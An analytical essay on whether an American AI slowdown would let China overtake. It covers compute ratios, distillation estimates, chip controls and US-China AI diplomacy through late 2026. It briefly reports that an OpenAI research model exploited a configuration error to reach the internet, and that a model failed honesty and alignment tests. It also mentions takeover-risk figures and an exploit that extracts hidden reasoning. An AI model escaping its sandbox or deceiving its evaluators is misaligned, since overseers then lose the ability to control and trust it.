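The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk sets out its steps. IFP starts with the top American companies' advantage in compute, which is about 16 times what their Chinese competitors have, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It uses the historical relation between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses the few available experiments, including those with R1, to estimate that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months, or half, of that lead.

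A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so the calculation makes each doubling worth about three and a quarter months. The 6.5 months won back through distillation are therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average.

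That match depends on the compute ratio, and other sources give smaller ones. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the US 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, or about five to one. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of just under eight months, leaving less than one month for distillation and all other factors to explain. Parrack's ratio of nine to one gives a lead of about ten months and leaves three. IFP's ratio is more relevant because it compares the developers that train frontier models. Epoch AI's figures also support a higher ratio, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Still, the 6.5-month figure depends on IFP's ratio being accurate.

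Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times article that quotes him puts the present gap at three to six months, so by his estimate, ending distillation could add slightly less than three to six months. The article doesn't explain his method. Anthropic claims in its paper on the US and China that action against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to IFP's figure of 13 months, which assumes only that distillation ends. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both kinds of action.

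ChinaTalk thinks IFP's figure is too low as a measure of all dependence, because Chinese developers also save time through cheaper data, theft and news of promising techniques. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. The figure may also be low because IFP's 13 months is the lead that compute alone should produce, with everything else equal. This assumes that Chinese developers know the same methods as American ones, but they learned some of those methods from the Americans.

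The estimate also helps narrow down the catch-up time. In IFP's calculation, a shortage of compute causes a fixed delay. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute reaches each level 13 months late, but advances at the leader's pace as long as its compute grows equally fast. After an American halt, China would therefore reach the old American level in 6.5 to 13 months. It would need less than 13 if American companies kept selling access to their last models, because Chinese developers could keep learning from them. But it would probably need more than 6.5, because there would be no newer American models to learn from. The AI Futures Project's figure of about a year is near the top of this range, and the loss of American research could make the true time longer.

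### Would followers miss it?

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they adopt new restrictions. Lambert thinks it helps but isn't a crucial factor in what Chinese models can do. He regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, possibly the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He thinks the larger campaigns could have meaningfully improved post-training, but token counts are a crude guide to their value. Researchers have often found that training on a strong model's output makes the student model worse for unexpected reasons.

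His main point is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Chinese companies' published research shows that they have built excellent systems for this kind of training, and they would still have those systems if they lost access to Claude.

Developers can also get worked examples without a stronger model. American developers pay scientists, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of people who could do this work. Distillation is mostly a cheaper and easier way to get the examples. A developer can also do without them. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been pre-trained. It learned to reason without a teacher model, although the process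 was less efficient and the result had some quirks.

These objections contradict IFP less than they seem to. IFP estimates what distillation has contributed, while its critics mostly describe what Chinese developers would do without distillation. If a company can replace half of what it gets from Claude by hiring experts, losing access would set it back only half as much as IFP's figure implies. But every replacement takes resources. Expert-written data takes money and time to organise, and reinforcement learning without good examples takes more compute, which Chinese companies lack. Lambert himself calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, so he would accept that Chinese companies gain from it. He mainly doubts that anyone can measure the gain in months.

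Chinese developers can keep what they have already copied, which favours the critics in the short run. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each generation of American models they distil brings lasting gains to the whole Chinese AI industry. Many Chinese companies release their weights, so others in China can build on their progress. Ending distillation would prevent further gains from it, but developers would still be building on models that contain the earlier gains.

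Chinese officials and commentators have mostly argued about whether distillation is theft, which doesn't show how much slower Chinese progress would have been without it. The American side has framed the issue that way. For example, Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing". AI Under Heaven reports that on 1 August the Communist Party's theory magazine *Qiushi* defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open, and dismissed the American complaints as "hegemonic behaviour". In meetings with American officials in July, Chinese regulators called distillation standard practice and said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. A Fudan University (2026) memo responding to Anthropic's February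 announcement points out that the company used the affair to argue for chip export controls, which is a fair reason to treat Anthropic's account with some caution.

### ByteDance's ban

One large Chinese company has renounced distillation, at least officially. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told its AI division, Seed, not to distil any models from outside the company. AI Under Heaven gives two reasons. According to The Information, ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation essentially copies what Claude can already do, so it would help ByteDance close the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader.

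The second reason is better evidence of dependence, because Zhang treated it as a habit that a company could give up if it accepted a setback. The Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance has other income and can offer weaker models for a while, but DeepSeek or Moonshot might not be able to. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some companies to distil from Claude rather than build their own training infrastructure, "just to be fast". If so, a company that lost access would first have to build that infrastructure, and its progress might slow more in the first year than afterwards. How much ByteDance loses by working without the leader's models is a separate question from whether it could later pass the leader.

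The ban is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. ByteDance had prohibited distillation of closed models since 2023, after distilling OpenAI's. The new rule also covers open-weight models, including those of Chinese competitors. Some of what ByteDance gave up in July may therefore be Chinese work, so its slippage can't all be attributed to dependence on the US.

### Autumn 2026 as a test

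The American companies then tried to impose something like ByteDance's rule on everyone else. In August they learned of an exploit that exposed their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide that reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90–99% less data. OpenAI's testers had recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts, and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer, so failed attempts cost money. It might lose 5–7% of its revenue because of these measures, which suggests that it takes them seriously.

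If IFP is right and the measures hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. The readings so far are mixed:

- In September, before the measures had had much time to work, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, according to Ahmed.
- Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Ahmed also reports.
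- In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, though the firm had just changed its method and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added.
- On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. He measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which is American, was 177 days behind.

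The gap does not clearly widen across these estimates. Raschka's three months is at the bottom of Mozilla's range, and the six or seven months that Epoch AI found is near the long-run average for Chinese models. Ahmed's nine months is a forecast of how large the gap could become under tighter defences.

But the gap had little time to widen, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence that the measures don't matter. A backward-looking gap can grow by at most one month per month. If all Chinese progress had stopped on 1 October, the gap would have been two months longer on 1 December. Losing distillation would only slow Chinese progress, so the change by December should be smaller, perhaps a month. That is much less than the five months of uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for DeepSeek's V3.2. Models released in the autumn had probably also learned from data their developers collected over the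 summer, when Alibaba's campaign was at its height.

Even if the gap had clearly widened, it would have been hard to say why. In the same months, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and on 16 November Washington announced further limits on chip sales. Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the American companies' new secrecy while also moving its software to Huawei's chips. Secrecy and chip problems would both slow Chinese developers, and a gap measured for China as a whole doesn't show how much each contributed. A run of strong American releases would also widen the gap.

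Comparing Chinese models across different fields might be a better test. Hiding a model's reasoning matters most when the answer is of little use without it, as in a mathematics problem whose solution is a single number. It matters less in programming, ChinaTalk explains, because the code and the steps an agent takes remain visible, and a developer can run tests to check whether the code works. If the measures are causing a widening gap, Chinese models should fall behind faster in mathematics than in programming, whereas a chip shortage should hurt both. If hiding reasoning does matter less in programming, the measures give the least protection in the field where MiniMax's February campaign concentrated, which is also the field that contributes most directly to automated AI research.

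ByteDance could help separate the effect of the new defences against distillation from the effect of tighter access to chips. It had already forbidden its staff to distil from closed American models, so the defences should have affected it little, but it rents Nvidia chips abroad and would be hurt by tighter limits on them. If ByteDance keeps pace with the frontier while companies that distilled fall back, the defences are the more likely cause. If they all fall back together, tighter access to chips is. This comparison assumes that ByteDance followed its own rule, which nobody outside the company has verified.

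## Whether a follower could carry the frontier forward

When Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's researchers to stop distilling, part of his reason was that copying helps a company catch up with a leader but not pass it. A follower that took over the frontier would have nobody to copy, so it would have to find out which ideas work and pay for the ones that fail, costs that it now partly avoids.

### What it costs to explore

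Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated those costs for three companies. They separated the final training runs that produce released models from everything else, such as small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had disclosed their total spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each one took, the efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them.

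| Company | Period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A follower that already knew what worked could in theory skip the exploration and repeat OpenAI's results for about a tenth of the cost. The Chinese figures suggest that the real discount is much smaller. Zhipu spends almost as large a share on exploration as OpenAI does. MiniMax spends a smaller share, as expected of the company that Anthropic accused in February of the largest copying campaign. But about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending may have gone on the video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs drops to about 12%, though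 this is an underestimate because the total still includes Hailuo research. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle how much followers save.

The same figures give a rough idea of what leading would cost. If MiniMax had to spend the same share of its budget on exploration as OpenAI, it would need about 2.4 times its budget to afford the same final runs, and Zhipu would need about 1.3 times. IFP counts a doubling of compute as worth about three and a quarter months, so this would set MiniMax back four months and Zhipu just over one.

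This probably overstates what followers could do, because a smaller budget doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed to find the next advance. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on exploration in 2024, more than 30 times MiniMax's entire budget for research and training. Leading has also become more expensive since then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 alone.

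### If one American company stops

The rivals of any single American company have already paid for their own exploration. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. A halt at OpenAI would therefore leave at least 85% with others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counted five American developers at the compute frontier at that time. Developers also rent computing capacity from one another, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok.

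In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In September, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

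Anthropic kept releasing models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, with Reuters dating Opus 5.5 to the 22nd, two days into OpenAI's second pause. By mid-November Anthropic also had Fable 5.2. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also attributes the comparison to OpenAI, so it is not an independent result.

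These weeks are good evidence that a company's rivals keep working while it pauses, which few people doubted, but much weaker evidence about whether the pauses delayed the frontier. Anthropic can't have built its September models in response to the pauses. Denain and Wu assume that companies spend the research compute for a model about three months before its release, which puts most of the work on Opus 5.5 in the early summer. The September releases were also partly price cuts. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical work.

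Any delay would have been too small to detect. OpenAI gains about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so 11 days of training add less than half a point, while the uncertainty in a single model's score can be several points. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not set back the global frontier, because the frontier includes unreleased models and OpenAI already had this one. Customers waited some weeks longer for an upgrade.

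The pause on internal use may matter more in future. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to reach that level. The more a company's own models contribute to its research, the more each day without them slows that research.

Rivals' plans are a better guide to what a longer pause by one company would do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to sell shares as making clear that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Rivals this close behind, or already level, would catch up in a few months at most, so even a very long halt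 by one company would delay the frontier by little more than that.

A chip shortage might slow the rivals slightly. Anthropic says demand for Claude already exceeds the compute it has. If a long pause at OpenAI led customers to switch to Claude, Anthropic would have to turn them away or serve them with chips it now uses for research.

### Developers in allied countries

An American law would bind all five companies but not developers in allied countries, which have little compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries together 10%, and expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. That 10% is close to what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, but dozens of countries share it and use much of it for things other than frontier models. To advance the frontier, a government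 or consortium would have to gather most of those chips in one project and pay for exploration on OpenAI's scale. The project would also start from behind, since no model from these countries has led Epoch's index since 2023.

Allied countries have more influence as suppliers than as developers. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chips, memory and the machines that produce them. Their governments could therefore do a lot to speed up or slow down a follower elsewhere, even though none of these countries has a developer that could take over the frontier.

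### If every American company slows

China is the only other country with developers close enough to take over the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. It does not show how it arrives at this figure, though the figure fits IFP's calculation.

AI Futures Project concludes that pacing by the US alone could gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. It still thinks the year is worth having, and adds that American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. In an illustration using numbers it says are invented, it supposes that a full-speed race would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that American regulation could cut this to around 40% while the US stayed ahead. The one-year limit assumes that China would move at full speed once it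 had caught up.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the American position. If the government limited companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research, ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a chunk of its lead over China, but probably not all of it. It expects longer delays before release would probably leave the true gap unchanged, and might widen it. The article gives this as a reason the US could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

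How much of its lead a country loses depends on how much regulation reduces its compute advantage, and light regulation would reduce it very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies, add 1–2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of about three days by IFP's conversion.

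Pacing proposals would make much deeper cuts. If American companies halved the compute they use to build better models, they would lose about three and a quarter months, half of the 6.5-month lead in IFP's calculation. Cutting it to a quarter would erase the whole lead. The AI Futures Project's proposed split goes further, leaving 5% of compute for capabilities. The group assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, for a total of 10%. Anthropic now devotes at least 66% of its compute to training, research and internal use, so its effective cut would be six- or sevenfold, setting it back nearly nine months.

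A nine-month loss is more than the present lead but less than the 13 months that compute alone should give the US. American companies would therefore still be about four months ahead if the slowdown also ended Chinese copying, but they would fall behind if copying continued as before. The loss would build up gradually because American companies would start with the models and methods they already had. ChinaTalk's conclusion seems right for moderate limits, but severe limits would need to be short or accompanied by effective action against copying. The conversion from compute to time is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten puts a tenfold advantage in compute at one to two years, so halving compute would set companies back three and a half to seven months.

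Limits on automated research could affect the US and China unequally. The AI Futures Project's rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, so the public would probably get new models before their developers could use them for research. The group sees this as an advantage because it gives society time to respond. But a Chinese developer could buy access to the newest American model, perhaps through the resellers that ChinaTalk describes, and use it for AI research months before the company that built it could. The rule would therefore slow the US more than China unless American companies could keep Chinese developers off their models.

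### The argument that American action alone would be enough

In *America First*, mtslive reasons that if Chinese models depend on American ones, their developers may be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead. Coordination among American companies might then also slow open models from the rest of the world. American companies could still keep their lead, because slowing public releases need not slow internal progress as much.

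The evidence for this is thin, and the essay calls its own argument speculation. It relies on a few posts on X, including a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to Kimi K3. It also notes that Chinese developers invented techniques now central to American models. It says a better measure would be the proportion of each non-American release that depends on the public capabilities of American models.

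Even a high proportion would not show that China would stop when America did. On IFP's figures, China would fall further behind without distillation but would keep advancing with its own chips. The essay also suggests that American companies would keep advancing the frontier internally, which would undermine the hoped-for global slowdown.

### Reasons China might overtake anyway

These estimates compare Chinese compute with American compute, which can mislead during a halt. Chips that an American company uses to serve customers do not advance the frontier, and China would need only enough compute to make the next advances, not as much as America has in total. China had 15% of the world's chips in 2024, at least as large a share as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and OpenAI can lead with that. If China gathered its chips in one project, it could plausibly lead as well.

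State money and planning could concentrate China's chips in one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts in 2026 to pool two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's total, in a national project. The leading American company has 15–20%. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, a lead of two to three months by IFP's conversion. This is the best argument that China could overtake, because pooling requires no new chips.

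By December 2026 there was little sign that Chinese developers were pooling chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get first pick of the best domestic ones, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are in a much weaker position and have to keep releasing models to raise money. To pool chips, Beijing would have to take them from its largest technology companies. Instead it has refused the H200, which leaves developers with less compute in the short run. Public money could keep the smaller developers alive, but it cannot buy chips that are banned from sale to China.

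China's share may also shrink. Mint cites IFP's estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling a further fifth. Losing both would leave about 55%, which on IFP's conversion would set China back by almost three months. The November rule on overseas data centres threatens the remote access. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at less than half its old pace.

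China also has a large supply of researchers, with four times America's population and twice as many new PhDs in science and engineering. This seems to matter more than the AI Futures Project allows when it argues that even a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would make little difference. In the Project's model of automated research, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster, because chips still limit how fast experiments can run. But if returns diminished at the same rate on a smaller scale, four times as many researchers would make progress up to 1.9 times faster, which would matter a great deal to a follower a few months behind.

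The better objection is that China's leading developers lack this advantage. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US that year were of Chinese origin. Hiring more people would not help much without chips for their experiments. One Shanghai investor told Mint that China's engineers might even leave the country if they could not get chips.

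Qian applies the same test to electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, which helps it run less efficient chips, but it can't turn the surplus into AI progress without more chips. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little reason to share the data they collect on their own platforms, so developers in both countries pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

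China's domestic chips might remove the shortage eventually, but probably not in two or three years. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP estimates that in 2026 the US will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The falling percentage does not mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. Feith and Anthropic both argue for tighter controls.

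The effect of a long halt depends on when China could make enough chips for itself. The AI Futures Project expects significant domestic production in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Astral Codex Ten also expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, China might be able to keep the frontier moving, though more slowly, without matching Nvidia's output. An American halt that began in 2027 would be mostly over before the expected rise in production if it lasted three years, but not if it lasted ten.

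Theft would be the quickest way for China to catch up. *Why America wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both research secrets and finished weights but never fully closes the gap, because American companies keep working and have more compute. If those companies stopped, stolen weights would let China skip the year it would otherwise need to catch up.

China would still need chips to go further, both for new training runs and to run the stolen model as an AI researcher. During a long American halt, any delay would depend entirely on how fast China could advance alone. A capability 12 months away at America's old pace would arrive on time if China matched that pace, but 12 months late if it advanced half as fast.

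## Whether China would race ahead or restrain itself

Estimates of how far China could advance the frontier during an American halt assume that it would try. If China caught up in a year and then continued at the old American pace, a 24-month American halt would delay the frontier by only 12 months. If China stopped once it had caught up, the delay would be the full 24 months, so 12 of those months depend on what Beijing and the Chinese companies want.

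American officials usually assume that China would race whatever the United States did. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, Beijing should already be putting all the compute and money it can find into the most capable models, taking any advanced chips it is offered, and refusing all limits.

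China might instead be mostly a follower. Its developers would then aim at what OpenAI and Anthropic had just shown to be possible, and without those targets they would drift towards cheaper models and useful products. A source made a similar point to AI Under Heaven, saying that DeepSeek would be building self-driving cars if not for ChatGPT. A third possibility is that China has its own reasons to hold back, such as fear of losing control of AI. In that case, we would expect Chinese companies to face rules that slow them down even now, while American companies are moving as fast as they can.

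China's present behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is racing or following, because in both cases it would chase the latest American models for as long as they kept coming. Only a long American slowdown would distinguish the two, and there hasn't been one. The closest events were restrictions on releases. According to the Center for American Progress, in the months before September the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 in July. But Moonshot must have done most of the work on that model before it could have reacted to the restrictions, and the restrictions did not stop anyone from developing the next model.

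### Where the money and the rules point

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026, in testimony published by Brookings, that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that raises output across the economy, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and public services. The latest Five-Year Plan gives priority to robots and other machines that act in the physical world ("embodied AI"), and they are also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

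These priorities are hard to reconcile with a government that would race regardless of the consequences, though Chan attributes them partly to shortages. Chinese companies have less capital and fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A country that can't afford to lead at the frontier has good reason to compete on cost and adoption, but it might change its priorities if the leaders stopped and it could catch up.

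The Chinese government and Chinese companies can also want different things. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, as Chan acknowledges. Even if Beijing did not share that ambition, a Chinese company could still pass a paused United States as long as the government left it alone and investors kept funding it.

The best evidence for racing is the chip programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, above all in semiconductors. But Chan says two rounds of American restrictions accelerated this effort. The first kept Huawei from using Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and the second began with the export controls of October 2022. China's chip drive is therefore a response to American controls more than to the speed of American models. A pause that left the controls in place would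 give Beijing no reason to relax the drive, so China would probably keep building the capacity to race even if it did not want to. Amodei's plan would tighten the controls.

By buying few of Nvidia's H200 chips, China has accepted slower AI progress now in return for a domestic chip supply later. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that wanted the best possible models next year would have bought as many as it could. China's choice does not show caution about AI itself, though, because a country that expects to compete for decades could do the same.

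China's binding rules on AI are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear, because they mostly apply at the point of release. Under measures in force since 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Newer rules cover AI that imitates human personality and companionship. The 2023 measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not restrict what a company trains and keeps in-house. Rules like these can lengthen American companies' lead in publicly released models without slowing the global frontier.

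Chinese institutions have also written frameworks for frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published one in 2025 with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It is voluntary, so it would restrain a developer only if the developer reached a threshold and chose to stop. Chinese companies' actual practice is less encouraging. Chan cites investigations, including by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found Chinese models behind American ones on basic safety features such as resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its rules.

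When Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, he called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts took this as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems. The think tank also sees a selfish motive for caution, because the Communist Party's first concern is to stay in power and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.

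Most of this evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about adoption and self-sufficiency than about reaching the frontier first, and has no settled policy on what to do if it got there. This gives little support to Bessent's certainty, or to the hope that China would stop because America had. Nothing in the Five-Year Plan or the rules ties Chinese development to the pace of American companies.

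### How China received the slowdown debate

Chinese state media treated the American argument of September 2026 as a quarrel between two groups who both wanted to hold China back. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report for the party-owned *Global Times*, Qi (2026) argued that the plea for safety in Amodei's essay was meant to protect the American lead, citing his calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told her that the warnings were "a packaged narrative for capital" that companies used to excuse huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

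Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that nothing would come of it. He said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". OpenAI paused in August and September, but only briefly and to fix its own safeguards, so the pauses did not refute his suspicion that no company would give up ground to a rival. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking. He said Americans assume that a rival country that got ahead would push them down, because they would do the same.

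None of these three commentators makes AI policy, and an English-language newspaper article is partly an effort to shape foreign opinion. The official response was vaguer. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, but he neither rejected nor offered a slowdown.

A post from the state broadcaster CCTV around the beginning of September was more specific. Observers widely took it to set out Beijing's conditions for talks with Washington, according to the Center for American Progress. The first was that the two sides separate real security threats from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules would bind its own companies, and the post named Anthropic in particular. Washington would have to investigate such companies and subject them to third-party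 audits before asking China to restrict releases. China also suggested joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm.

The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is already mostly met. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to accept might go further if Beijing trusted them. The first condition is harder to meet because some capabilities, such as finding software flaws better than any person can, are both a threat and a commercial advantage.

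Xi has also made open access to AI part of his foreign policy and promised advanced models to the developing world, which gives him another reason to dislike limits on them designed in Washington. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries.

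### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in the United States in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, under the same officials. This makes CCTV's first condition harder to meet, because trade negotiators have to deal with the competition that the AI talks are supposed to set aside. China also wanted the United States to loosen its limits on advanced chips.

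Just before the summit on 24 September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports both this claim and Xi's opening remarks, which did not mention the pace of development. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that their competition should be "a race of catching up with one another". If Trump reported Xi's private views correctly, neither leader wanted a brake on AI.

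The summit produced two commitments on AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the governments would hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version was almost the same, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House claimed that Beijing had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026), though the Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

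Before the first round of talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI. The governments agreed on the emergency line and on a date for more talks. The other four proposals, which had more to do with the speed of development, did not appear in either government's account.

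The talks that followed went the same way. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips and on Chinese access to overseas data centres. Trump then told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He and Xi did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies still needed to keep their lead.

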